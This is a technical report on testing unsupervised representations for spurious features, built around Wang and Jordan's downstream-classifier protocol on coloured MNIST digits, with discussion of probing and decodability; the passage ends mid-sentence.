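# Testing Unsupervised Representations for Spurious Features with a Downstream Classifier under Domain Shift

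## Representations, spurious attributes and the question the test asks

Representation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an encoder, turns raw data into a much shorter list of numbers, called a representation, for other programs to use. In symbols, the encoder f turns an input X into a representation Z = f(X). A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of 784 pixel values; its representation might consist of 64 numbers or fewer. A training procedure adjusts the encoder's internal weights over many examples until the output meets some objective. Nobody decides in advance what each number should stand for, so researchers have to investigate that after training.

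Suppose every picture shows a 3 or an 8 in red or green ink, and in the encoder's training pictures most 3s were red and most 8s were green. Someone now wants to use the representation to tell 3s from 8s. If the encoder recorded the shape of the digit, this will work on any picture. If it recorded only the colour, it will seem to work on pictures like the training ones but will misclassify red 8s. Wang and Jordan (2022) ran experiments on digits of this kind in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*.

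### Training an encoder without labels

In supervised training, each picture comes with a label Y, here the name of the digit, and the encoder learns whatever helps predict it. Unsupervised training has only the pictures, so it needs another target.

An autoencoder uses the input picture as its training target. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from Z, and training penalises the difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Z therefore has to contain the information the decoder needs. Ink colour affects every pixel of a stroke, so the decoder could not reliably reproduce those pixels if Z contained no information about it.

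Contrastive learning works by matching. The procedure makes two altered copies, or views, of each picture, for instance by cropping it, shifting it or changing its colours. It then trains the encoder to give two views of one picture similar representations and views of different pictures dissimilar ones. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, write the usual loss, the quantity that training makes small, as

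L = −E[ log ( exp h(v₁, v₂) / Σⱼ exp h(v₁, v₂ⱼ) ) ]

where h scores how well two views match, v₂ is the true partner of v₁, and the sum runs over a set of candidate partners. The loss is low when the true partner scores far above the others. Anything that the two views have in common can help to achieve that. If the alterations shift the digit but leave its ink alone, colour is as good a clue as shape.

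After either kind of training, the user freezes the encoder, which means its weights no longer change. The user then trains a second, usually much smaller program, called the downstream classifier, to predict Y from Z. This classifier is often linear: it multiplies each number in Z by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A linear classifier used this way is called a linear head.

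### Core features, spurious attributes and domain shift

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label. For the digits, it is the shape of the strokes. A spurious attribute, written A, is a property that correlates with the label in some data but does not determine it. Here, it is ink colour.

Domain shift is any difference between the data a program was trained on and the data it has to work on. In the kind that matters here, the link between Y and A changes while the link between Y and the core feature stays the same. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of 3s and 8s, with 90% of the 3s in red and 90% of the 8s in green. A program that uses only colour identifies 90% of these digits correctly. If a coin toss determines each digit's colour instead, the same program's accuracy falls to 50%, and if the colours are swapped, so that 90% of the 3s are green and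 90% of the 8s are red, it falls to 10%. A program that uses shape does equally well on all three sets.

Widely used encoders have the same weakness. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a downstream classifier on representations from PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two sources. Overall accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier labelled every scan from the first source, a long-established American collection, correctly. On the second, a more varied set gathered by researchers on GitHub, accuracy fell to 75.2%, and the classifier labelled 40% of the COVID-negative scans as positive. The team then examined which parts of two images made their representations similar, and traced the similarity between COVID-positive scans to their text annotations.

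*Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, examined general-purpose image encoders. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, treated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every picture, accuracy at classifying trucks by type fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself, but all three responded to the people in photographs of fish. A fall in accuracy alone does not show whether the encoder lost information about the truck, or kept information about both the truck and the logo and the classifier used the logo.

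### Why the objective cannot pick the right feature

An unsupervised objective does not specify the later task, and the same attribute can be a nuisance in one task and essential to another. *Learning Representations with Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Histopathology Applications* (2021) gives an example from tissue microscopy. Colour is a distraction when the task is to find tumours in slides with the routine H&E stain, but it may be essential when the task is to score an immunohistochemical stain. An encoder that must either keep or drop colour cannot suit both tasks. Similarly, a later task could require sorting the digits by ink colour.

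Tian and colleagues showed the dependence in a toy experiment. They built short videos in which a digit moves across a photograph, with the digit, its position and the background class independent of one another in each frame. They then controlled which of these three factors the two views shared, trained an encoder contrastively on each version, froze it and fitted linear heads. With ten classes, random guessing gives an error of about 90%.

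| What the two views shared | Error in naming the digit | Error in naming the background |
|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 16.8% | 88.6% |
| Background only | 88.6% | 51.7% |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% |

The first two rows are as expected. The third is more troubling because the views shared the digit, yet the encoder failed to keep it in a form that a linear head could use. Tian and colleagues suspect that the background carries more information and so provides a shortcut for matching the views. This is one artificial dataset, and a more flexible classifier might have found traces of the digit. Even so, it is a clear case of training failing to capture a usable feature that was available. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) similarly argues from theory that contrastive models can overfit to what the views share, and that the resulting representation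 may then lack information that a later task needs.

Training without labels also has an advantage. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* that a supervised encoder need not learn both of two equally predictive features, since one is enough to predict the label. An unsupervised objective rewards encoding more of the input. By this argument, an encoder trained without labels on the coloured digits might well encode both shape and colour. Whether it would then count as "non-spurious" depends on how the term is defined.

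### Two senses of "non-spurious"

A representation Z can be non-spurious in two senses. The first is that it contains the core features, so a classifier can recover the label from Z without help from the label's correlation with A. The second is that it contains no spurious information, so no classifier can recover the unwanted attribute A from Z.

An encoder that records both shape and colour meets the first condition but fails the second. The second is usually much harder to meet, but meeting it does not guarantee the first, because an encoder that gives every picture the same representation records neither the colour nor the digit.

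Checking that a representation contains no colour information makes sense only on data in which digit and colour are independent. If 90% of the 8s are green, knowing that a digit is an 8 is enough to guess its colour correctly 90% of the time, so even a representation that perfectly recorded shape alone would appear to contain colour information.

Shi and colleagues showed that a representation can succeed in the first sense and fail in the second. Each of their images joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a plane. In the training data, the 0 always appears with a car and the 1 with a plane. After training, they froze the encoders and fitted linear heads on images whose digits and photographs were paired at random. The photograph serves here as the core feature and the digit as the spurious attribute. With encoders trained by matching altered views of images, the heads averaged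 86.1% accuracy on the photograph and 99.8% on the digit. With autoencoders, they averaged 79.9% and 99.8%. Both kinds of encoder therefore kept the core feature, but they also kept the spurious attribute almost perfectly. With the supervised encoder, accuracy on the photograph was 51.5%, little better than chance, so that encoder failed in both senses.

Tian and colleagues combine the two conditions in a formal ideal. They define the optimal representation for a task as the minimal sufficient statistic for its label. A representation Z is sufficient if Y can be predicted from it as accurately as from the full input, and minimal if it contains no other information. Sufficiency is close to the presence of core features, and minimality is close to the absence of spurious information. The rest of this report uses separate terms for the two, because evidence for one is often not evidence for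 the other.

### Non-spuriousness as a probability of sufficiency

Wang and Jordan, whose paper first appeared in 2021 and reached its revised form in February 2022, give "non-spurious" a causal definition. They assume that annotators look at each picture and label what they see, so that the picture causes the label. A representation is then non-spurious to the degree that the features it captures are sufficient causes of that label. To measure the degree they use the probability of sufficiency, a quantity from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation:

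PS = P( Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y )

The counterfactual Y(Z = z) is the label that a picture would have had if its representation had been set to z. The bar means "given that". The full expression is the probability that, when the representation is not z and the label is not y, setting the representation to z and leaving everything else unchanged would change the label to y.

Wang and Jordan illustrate this with dogs. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog makes it a picture of a dog, whereas adding grass does not, however often dogs and grass occur together. For the digits, suppose y is "8". If Z records shape, closing the two open loops of a 3 makes annotators call it an 8, so the probability of sufficiency is 1. If Z records only colour, changing a red 3 to green leaves it a 3, so the probability is 0.

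What about an encoder that records both? Setting Z to "8-shaped and green" turns any 3 into an 8, so this representation also scores 1. The formula therefore tracks the presence of core features and tolerates surplus colour. Colour counts against the encoder only in a companion quantity, the probability of necessity, by which Wang and Jordan define the efficiency of a representation:

PN = P( Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y )

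The probability of necessity is the chance that a green 8 stops being labelled "8" when Z changes to another value. If Z represents shape alone, the label always changes. If Z represents shape and colour, one of the other values is "8-shaped and red", which leaves the label in place. The probability then drops to two thirds if the four combinations of digit and colour are equally common.

### Why the definition needs an indirect test

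The formula uses the label that the same picture would have had with a different representation, but a dataset records only one representation and one label for each picture. With a learned encoder, Z is a vector of unnamed numbers, and no one even knows which pixel changes would set it to z without changing anything else.

Experiments would help but would not determine the probability of sufficiency. If we switched a feature on and off at random, we might find that half the items have the label y either way. This could happen because the feature has no effect, in which case the probability of sufficiency is 0. It could also happen because switching the feature on gives half the items the label y and removes it from the other half, in which case the probability is 1. The averages are identical in both cases. A single collection of pictures provides even less information than an experiment.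 If every 3 in it is red and every 8 is green, no statistic computed from it can separate the effect of shape from the effect of colour. Under extra assumptions, Wang and Jordan derive a lower bound for a related causal quantity that can be computed from such a collection.

To assess encoders trained without labels, researchers measured an observable consequence of a good representation, which is how well a classifier can predict the digit from it. They fitted the classifier on labelled data in which the digit was no longer correlated with spurious features such as ink colour. Colour doesn't help in such data, so good predictions have to draw on the digit itself. The test therefore measures whether the representation Z contains the core features.

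## The original protocol, step by step

Wang and Jordan describe the test in three sentences in appendix G.4 of their paper. They left the passage unchanged when they published the paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

Three sentences leave a good deal for the reader to fill in. Written out in full, the procedure is:

1. Train the encoder f on unlabelled correlated data, in which the spurious attribute A goes with the digit.
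2. Freeze f.
3. Take labelled decorrelated data, in which A is statistically independent of the digit, and divide them into a training part and a held-out part.
4. Compute Z = f(X) for each image in the training part, and fit a downstream classifier that predicts the label Y from Z.
5. Compute Z for each held-out image, and count how often the classifier's prediction matches Y.
6. Compare the resulting accuracy with the accuracy of random guessing and with the highest accuracy that any classifier could attain on these data.

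Wang and Jordan do not mention freezing the encoder, but their wording implies it, since they learn the mapping from the representations and not from the images. If the encoder kept training in step 4, it could learn the shape of the digits from the new labels, and the score would then be a poor measure of what it had learned from the unlabelled training. Testing on held-out images in step 5 prevents a classifier from scoring well just by memorising its training examples.

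The appendix does not specify what kind of classifier to use or how many labelled images to give it. In the 2024 version, Wang and Jordan add the optimiser settings and a link to their code, so anyone repeating the experiment exactly would have to look there.

### The coloured and shifted digits

The data derive from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), in which Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the greyscale MNIST digits red or green. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the procedure. Digits 0 to 4 receive the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 receive the label 1. The procedure then flips a random quarter of the labels. Finally, each image gets a colour that agrees with its resulting label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test set.

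*Fishr* (2021) explains that a model that ignored colour and used only the digit's shape could reach only 75% accuracy on the test set, because a quarter of the labels are flipped and no longer match the digit. A model that used only colour would reach 80% or 90% on the training sets. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted this imbalance so that any method that only minimises training error would do better by using colour.

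Wang and Jordan still flipped 25% of the labels, but they used only 3s and 8s and coloured each image according to its digit instead of its flipped label. A 3 is red with probability p and green with probability 1 − p, and an 8 is the other way round. In the 2022 text, both digits are red with probability p, which would make colour useless as a clue. Wang and Jordan corrected this in 2024. Wang adds in *Representation Learning*, a set of slides on the same work, that the flips affect both training and test labels.

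Colouring by digit reverses the ranking of the two clues. Colour is now an imperfect copy of the digit, so it cannot predict the label better than the digit does. If a classifier still relies on colour in these data, it is probably because colour is easier to learn.

For the experiment on encoders trained without labels, Wang and Jordan added another spurious attribute, a small displacement of the image. They list four shifts as horizontal and vertical movements: (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). They number these from 0 to 3 and make the number correlate strongly with the digit. The shift (0, 1) appears twice in both versions of the paper, and one of the two is probably a slip for (0, 0), which would leave the image in place. They also don't explain how the four shifts are divided among the digits. If someone followed the printed list and gave shifts 0 and 1 mostly to the 3s and shifts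 2 and 3 mostly to the 8s, the displacement (0, 1) would be common in both digits and would barely help distinguish them.

In step 3's labelled data, colour and displacement must both be uncorrelated with the digit. The arithmetic is easier to follow with colour alone.

### A worked example with 10,000 images

For example, a dataset might contain 5,000 images of the digit 3 and 5,000 of the digit 8. In the correlated data, the colour matches the digit in 90% of images, with red for 3s and green for 8s. In the decorrelated data, a coin toss determines the colour of each image. The table gives the expected numbers.

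| Digit and colour | Correlated data | Decorrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Red 3 | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Green 3 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Red 8 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Green 8 | 4,500 | 2,500 |

A quarter of the images in each cell have the wrong label. Of the 4,500 red 3s, for example, 3,375 are labeled "3" and 1,125 are labeled "8".

If the representation records only colour, the best a classifier can do on the correlated data is to answer "3" for red and "8" for green. Its answer matches the label for the 3,375 red 3s labelled "3" and for the 125 red 8s whose label was randomly flipped to "3". The green images add another 3,375 + 125 correct answers, for a total of 7,000 out of 10,000, or 70%.

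On the decorrelated data, the same rule correctly classifies 1,875 of the red 3s and 625 of the red 8s, or 2,500 of the 5,000 red images. The result is the same for the green images, so accuracy is 50%. Retraining the classifier does not help, because half the images of each color are labeled "3".

If a representation records only the digit, a classifier using it can answer "3" for every 3 and "8" for every 8. These answers are correct for three quarters of each cell, so accuracy is 75% on both the correlated data (3,375 + 375 + 375 + 3,375 = 7,500 correct) and the decorrelated data (4 × 1,875 = 7,500 correct).

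One formula covers all these cases. If a classifier identifies the digit correctly in a share r of the images, and its mistakes are unrelated to the flips, then

accuracy = 0.75r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.5r

The second term covers cases where the classifier gets the digit wrong but matches the label because the label was flipped. For the colour rule, r is 0.9 on the correlated data and 0.5 on the decorrelated data, which again gives 70% and 50%. The table below adds two more representations. In each column, the classifier is trained and tested on the same kind of data.

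| What the representation records | Correlated data | Decorrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 70% | 50% |
| Digit only | 75% | 75% |
| Digit and colour | 75% | 75% |
| A blurred digit, wrong in one image out of ten | 70% | 70% |

On correlated data, an encoder that ignores the digit and one that records it slightly inaccurately both score 70%, but on decorrelated data their scores differ by 20 points. An encoder that records both colour and digit scores the same as one that records only the digit, because colour adds nothing once the classifier knows the digit.

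The formula also explains the comparison in step 6. Scores on these data range from 50% for guessing to 75% at best, so a score of 60% should be judged against that range rather than against 100%. Solving 0.60 = 0.25 + 0.5r gives r = 0.7, so the classifier identifies the digit correctly in 70% of images.

### The four encoders

Wang and Jordan used the test to compare their own method, CAUSAL-REP, with three others. CAUSAL-REP builds on the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity. It combines them into the probability that setting the representation to z would produce the label y and that setting it to something else would remove y. The method maximises a lower bound on this probability:

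P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z))

Here "do" stands for an intervention that changes the picture so that its representation takes the given value. The bound is large when the label y is common after the change to z and rare after a change to any other value.

All this presupposes a label, and unsupervised training has none. Wang and Jordan therefore make one up. They produce several altered copies of each image and tag every copy with the number of its original. The encoder's task is to tell from a copy which original it came from, which researchers call instance discrimination. In outline, the training then goes like this:

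1. Fit a probabilistic model that explains each image by a few hidden variables C, which stand for whatever makes the pixels vary together.
2. Check that each image determines its own C almost exactly.
3. Train the encoder so that each number in Z has a high lower bound as a cause of the image tags, with C and the other numbers in Z held fixed. A penalty discourages any number that C alone could predict.

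The penalty probably does much to keep colour out of Z. C is likely to include the ink colour, so a number in Z that repeated the colour would incur the penalty. The method does need training data with some exceptions to the pairing of colour and digit. Wang and Jordan point out that if every 3 in the training data were red and every 8 green, CAUSAL-REP would capture neither the colour nor the digit.

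One competing model is a contrastive encoder whose two views of an image differ by a random shift. The displacement of the original then does little to help match the views, but colour still helps. Another is a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that assigns each image a probability distribution over representations instead of a single representation. The last is an ordinary neural network that learns to predict the image tags directly. Colour helps this network because knowing the ink rules out about half of the originals.

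### What Wang and Jordan found

The experiment varies the strength of the spurious correlation from 0.1 to 0.9, and Wang and Jordan plot the accuracies in figure 5b. CAUSAL-REP stays close to the highest attainable accuracy throughout, and it beats the other encoders when the correlation is high. The contrastive encoder gets worse once the correlation exceeds 0.7. Wang and Jordan attribute this to the choice of alterations, because shifting the views stops the encoder from relying on displacement but not on colour.

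The highest attainable accuracy should again be 75%, provided that the shifted data have the same share of flipped labels as the coloured data they imitate. With two equally common digits and two equally common colours, a match rate of m corresponds to a correlation of 2m − 1. The 90% match in the worked example is therefore a correlation of 0.8, and a correlation of 0.7 is an 85% match. However, the graph's axis refers to the correlation between colour and label, which cannot exceed 0.5 when a quarter of the labels are flipped. The values up to 0.9 must refer either to the digit before the flips or to the probability p. If they refer to p, the contrastive encoder begins to fail at a match of 70% rather than 85%.

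The result is some evidence for CAUSAL-REP, but it comes from the method's designers and one artificial dataset. The contrastive encoder was also at a disadvantage that randomly recolouring the views might have removed.

### Which data the classifier learns from

In section 2.4.5, where they report the experiment, Wang and Jordan write only that they fit a prediction model to the label and test it on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the training set. They mention only in the appendix that the classifier learns from decorrelated data. A reader of the main text could also easily misread the graph by assuming that the classifier learns from the same correlated images as the encoder, which is how the paper's supervised experiments work.

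In the 2024 version, Wang and Jordan describe the test data as having the opposite correlation to the training data. This is compatible with the appendix, because a classifier could be trained on decorrelated images and then tested on reversed ones. Reversed images can give odd scores when the representation records only colour. The classifier then finds no real pattern in its decorrelated training data and may learn either of the two possible colour rules by chance. With a match of 10%, one rule scores 30% and the other 70%. Both score 50% on decorrelated images, which is why step 5 uses them.

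The choice of training data matters more, because it changes what a low score means. An encoder might record both the digit and the colour perfectly. If the classifier is trained on correlated data, both features predict the label, and it may well rely on colour. It will then score 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30% on reversed images, even though Z contains the digit. If the classifier is trained on decorrelated data, colour doesn't help predict the label, so a competent classifier will use the digit and score 75% with the same encoder.

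Under the appendix's protocol, given enough labelled images, the score falls only if the encoder has lost some information about the digit or has recorded it in a form that the classifier cannot easily use, so the presence of colour alone does not explain a fall.

A stronger correlation could plausibly cause such a loss. If an encoder has to tell images apart and already records colour, also recording the digit adds one bit of information when the two are independent, but only about 0.47 bits when colour matches the digit 90% of the time. If the representation has limited room, the encoder may drop the digit.

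This affects how much of the contrastive encoder's decline Wang and Jordan's explanation can account for. If the classifier learnt from correlated data, the decline could occur simply because the encoder recorded colour and the classifier used it. If the classifier learnt from decorrelated data, as the appendix describes, colour must also have displaced the digit or made it harder to extract, and the accuracy curve alone cannot show which happened.

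## What a high or a low score implies

Wang and Jordan justify their test with the claim that a representation can predict the digit label well only if it captured the digit's features during unsupervised training. They give no proof. Part of the claim follows from a short argument about probabilities, but that argument supports less than their wording suggests and doesn't apply to low scores.

### The independence argument

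Two variables are independent if knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. The argument has two premises about the images used for scoring. One is that the colour A is independent of the label Y, which researchers arrange when they build decorrelated data. The other is that Z is independent of Y given A. This means that among images of the same colour, the representations of images labelled "3" have the same distribution as those of images labelled "8". An encoder that records only ink colour satisfies this premise. Then

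P(Z = z | Y = y) = Σₐ P(Z = z | A = a, Y = y) P(A = a | Y = y)

= Σₐ P(Z = z | A = a) P(A = a)

= P(Z = z)

The first line sums over the two colours. In the second, Y drops out of the left-hand factor because of the premise about Z, and out of the right-hand factor because of the premise about colour, so Z is independent of Y.

A classifier that sees only Z must therefore answer "3" equally often for both labels, say in a share q of cases. If a share π of the images have the label "3", its accuracy is

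qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π)

This is a weighted average of π and 1 − π, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. That larger share is the base rate, the accuracy of always predicting the more common label. If the labels are equally common, every such classifier scores 50%.

A score above the base rate therefore means that at least one premise is false. If colour is independent of the label, the representations of 3s and 8s must differ among images of the same colour, so Z contains label information that does not come through colour alone.

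The argument holds for any classifier, regardless of how it was trained. If a head trained on correlated images scores above the base rate on decorrelated ones, that score is equally good evidence.

Beating the base rate is also much easier than predicting well. An encoder might reach the 60% in the earlier example by recording one crude clue, such as how much ink is on the left side of the image, where an 8 closes its loops.

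### What the argument assumes

Colour has to be independent of the label in the test images, because even a small correlation can raise the score. If colour matches the digit in 55% of the images instead of 50%, a colour-only representation can score 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 52.5%. With 5,000 test images, that is about three and a half standard errors above chance, so a researcher could easily mistake it for evidence that the representation encodes shape.

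With several spurious attributes, A must stand for all of them together. Suppose every 3 is either red and centred or green and shifted, and every 8 is either red and shifted or green and centred, with all four kinds equally common. Half of each digit's images are red and half are shifted, so neither attribute alone correlates with the digit, but the two together identify it perfectly. Wang and Jordan ask only that the digit features be uncorrelated with the spurious ones, and a dataset could meet that condition for each attribute separately without meeting the argument's requirement for all of them together.

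The test images must also be held out, because otherwise the classifier could memorise their labels even if Z contained only colour and random noise that identified each image.

Finally, the argument concerns what Z contains, whereas Wang and Jordan's claim concerns what the encoder captured during training. Language model researchers call the same procedure probing and the downstream classifier a probe. Belinkov's (2021) review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*, cites several studies in which probes recovered substantial information even from networks with random weights. An untrained encoder might therefore pass the digit test too, since a random transformation of the pixels can preserve much of the digit's shape.

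Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found a related problem with sentence encoders in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When a network started from pretrained word representations, a probe identified the tense of a sentence's main verb with 82.5% accuracy. When the same kind of network started from random word representations, accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the information about tense had come from the pretraining. Similarly, a researcher would need to know an encoder's score on the digits before training in order to attribute its later score to that training.

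### Spurious information can remain

An encoder that copies its input can pass the test. If Z = X, the representation contains the digit's shape and the colour of every pixel. Any other encoder computes its representation from X, so that representation can't contain more information about the label than the copy does. With a flexible enough classifier and enough labelled images, the copy gets the highest attainable score.

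The extra colour information doesn't lower the score, as the worked example with 10,000 images showed. The autoencoders that Shi and colleagues tested on joined images likewise kept both the photograph and a nearly perfect record of the spurious digit. Detecting such spurious information requires a separate measurement, such as a classifier that predicts the spurious feature A from the representation Z.

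### The captured feature need not be a cause

The independence argument rules out only the attributes that the researchers listed. Suppose most of the 8s in a collection came from people who press hard, so stroke thickness matches the digit in 90% of the images. The researchers randomise the colour but overlook the thickness. An encoder that records thickness and nothing else about the digit then scores 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%, only five points below the ceiling.

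A spurious attribute is just as easy to overlook in CXR-14, a collection of chest X-rays. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used it to test networks on detecting a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Most of the positive images show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A representation that recorded only the drain would predict the diagnosis well in any test set that mixed treated and untreated patients in the usual proportions. Izmailov and colleagues tested how well the networks distinguished healthy scans from those of treated patients and, separately, from those of untreated patients, and reported the worse result. They could separate the two groups of patients only because earlier researchers had noticed the drains.

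The chest drain and the visible edge of the collapsed lung, which is the sign a radiologist would want a program to find, are both effects of the disease. The score can't distinguish causes from effects because it depends only on how often each representation occurs with each label, and those frequencies could be the same in either case.

Wang and Jordan assume that annotators label what they see, so the digit's shape causes the label. If the label instead recorded which digit the writer meant to write, the shape would be an effect of the label. The images and the score could stay the same, but the shape would no longer meet Wang and Jordan's causal definition of non-spuriousness.

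Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, define a core feature by its stability instead. A feature is core if the distribution of the label given that feature is the same in the training and test data. Their theorems apply whether core features cause the label or result from it. This definition suits the test better, because a user who wants accurate predictions on new data needs a stable feature and may not care about the direction of causation. But a single decorrelated dataset is weak evidence of stability. Thickness could predict the digit in that dataset but not in digits from other writers.

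### Classifiers trained on correlated data

A high score shows that some classifier can predict the label from Z. A classifier fitted to ordinary, correlated data may still rely on spurious features in Z.

Izmailov and colleagues measured the difference on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds over water. They first trained a network in the standard way. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst, was 68.8%. They then froze the encoder and replaced the final linear layer with a new one fitted on held-out images in which all the combinations were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose to 91.1%, so the representation already contained much of the information about the birds.

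Izmailov and colleagues repeated this with a network trained by group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. Refitting the final layer took it from 90.6% to 90.0%, slightly below the ordinary network. Across their datasets, specialised training of this kind improved results by at most one or two points once the final layer was refitted. They conclude that such methods mostly improve how the last layer weights the features, and do little to improve the features themselves. These networks were all trained with labels, so the figures may not carry over to unsupervised encoders, but the last layer can make the same weighting error on any frozen representation that contains both features.

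Better fitting would not necessarily solve the problem. Ye and colleagues show that even the best predictor on correlated data may put most of its weight on the spurious feature. In a simplified version of their model, the core feature is a number s, and the label and the spurious feature u are

y = s + e₁ and u = y + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent random errors with mean zero and variances v₁ and v₂. A predictor that gives weight α to s and 1 − α to u has the error

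αs + (1 − α)u − y = −αe₁ + (1 − α)e₂

Its mean squared error is α²v₁ + (1 − α)²v₂, which is smallest when

α = v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

If v₁ is 1 and v₂ is 0.25, the best weight on the core feature s is only 0.2. In this model's shifted data, u is just e₂, which contains no information about the label, so the predictor recovers only a fifth of the core signal and adds noise from u. A head refitted on shifted data would put all its weight on s, and its only remaining error would come from the errors in the label.

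Even a well-trained classifier can fail this way whenever the spurious feature correlates more strongly with the label than the core feature does. A user who plans to fit a classifier on correlated data therefore needs to test that classifier too, because the encoder's score on decorrelated data is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform.

### When the label is present but the score is low

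The score can be low even when the encoder has preserved the digit, because the classifier may be unable to use the form in which the encoder stored it.

Let A be +1 for red and −1 for green, and let Y be +1 for a 3 and −1 for an 8. No labels are flipped here, and the four combinations of color and digit are equally common. The encoder produces two numbers, A and the product of A and Y.

| Image | A | Y | Z = (A, A × Y) |
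|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3 | +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) |
| Red 8 | +1 | −1 | (+1, −1) |
| Green 3 | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) |
| Green 8 | −1 | −1 | (−1, +1) |

A linear classifier computes w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + b and predicts "3" if the result is positive. The results for the red 3 and the green 3 add up to 2b because the weights cancel, and so do the results for the red 8 and the green 8. To get all four right, the classifier would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be zero or negative, which is impossible because both sums equal 2b. It can get three right, for example by predicting "3" only when Z₁ + Z₂ is greater than 1. This rule misclassifies only the green 3, so its accuracy is 75%.

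A nonlinear classifier can multiply the two numbers. Since A × A is always 1, the product is Y, and the classifier gets all four right.

In practice, a linear head would probably do worse than 75%. Each of the two numbers is uncorrelated with the label, so logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier, fits best with both weights at zero and gives each digit a probability of one half for every image. A researcher who saw a score of about 50% might conclude that the encoder had recorded only colour, even though Z determines the digit exactly.

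The example also shows that an attribute can be useless alone and still help to decode the label. Colour is independent of the digit here, and so is the second number, which is +1 for half of the 3s and half of the 8s. But a classifier that uses both can recover the digit, because +1 means "3" in a red image and "8" in a green one. Deleting the colour from this representation to make it less spurious would lower the best possible accuracy from 100% to 50%.

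All of this is consistent with the independence argument. Among the red images alone, the representations of 3s and 8s differ, so Z contains label information beyond colour.

Real systems also hold information in forms that are hard to use. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process the signal further before a linear classifier could identify the object from it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise notes that when a linear probe fails on a neural network, the structure it was meant to find may still be there.

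In Wang and Jordan's experiment, the contrastive encoder's score fell as the colour correlation rose. If a more flexible classifier recovered the lost accuracy on held-out images, the representation must have encoded the digit. If it didn't, the digit might be missing from the representation, or the classifier might have had too few labelled images to learn from.

### Decodable information and used information

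Researchers have long debated whether a language model uses the information that a probe can decode from it. Belinkov points out that researchers train the model and the probe separately, so the probe's accuracy is not direct evidence of how the model makes its predictions.

Ravichander and colleagues tested this by training some sentence encoders only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe then identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. In an artificial task, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller representations retained less information about it, which fits the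 idea that an encoder with limited capacity drops information that does not help with its training objective.

Some researchers intervene on the model instead, changing its representations to see whether its output changes. Belinkov's review describes two such studies with conflicting results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's representations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. They concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's representations and found that removing an easily decoded property sometimes did little harm. Both conclusions can hold if models use some decodable properties and not others.

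More recent experiments support that reading. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a network that counts black shapes in a picture by dividing it into patches and computing a list of numbers for each. In the final layers, a probe could predict the total count with over 90% accuracy from the numbers for a patch containing a shape. But replacing those numbers with ones from a picture with a different count did not change the network's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as left over from earlier processing.

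Huang and Chang found the reverse in the middle layers, where probes recovered the count poorly from these patches but replacing the numbers changed the network's answer. A probe can therefore miss information that the network can use, so it is also risky to conclude from a probe's failure that the information is absent. Ravichander and colleagues had suggested that failure can be more informative than success, because a model can't use information it doesn't have. Huang and Chang's evidence comes from one network and 20 pairs of simple pictures, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a probe's failure doesn't always mean the information is missing.

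*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe recovered the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy in cases where the language model itself had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe that distinguishes true from false statements inside the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Only 12 of the 100 internal features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing shared features changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed it for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%.

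How someone fits the probe may explain part of the mismatch. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. For a direction v in the representation, the fitted weight is

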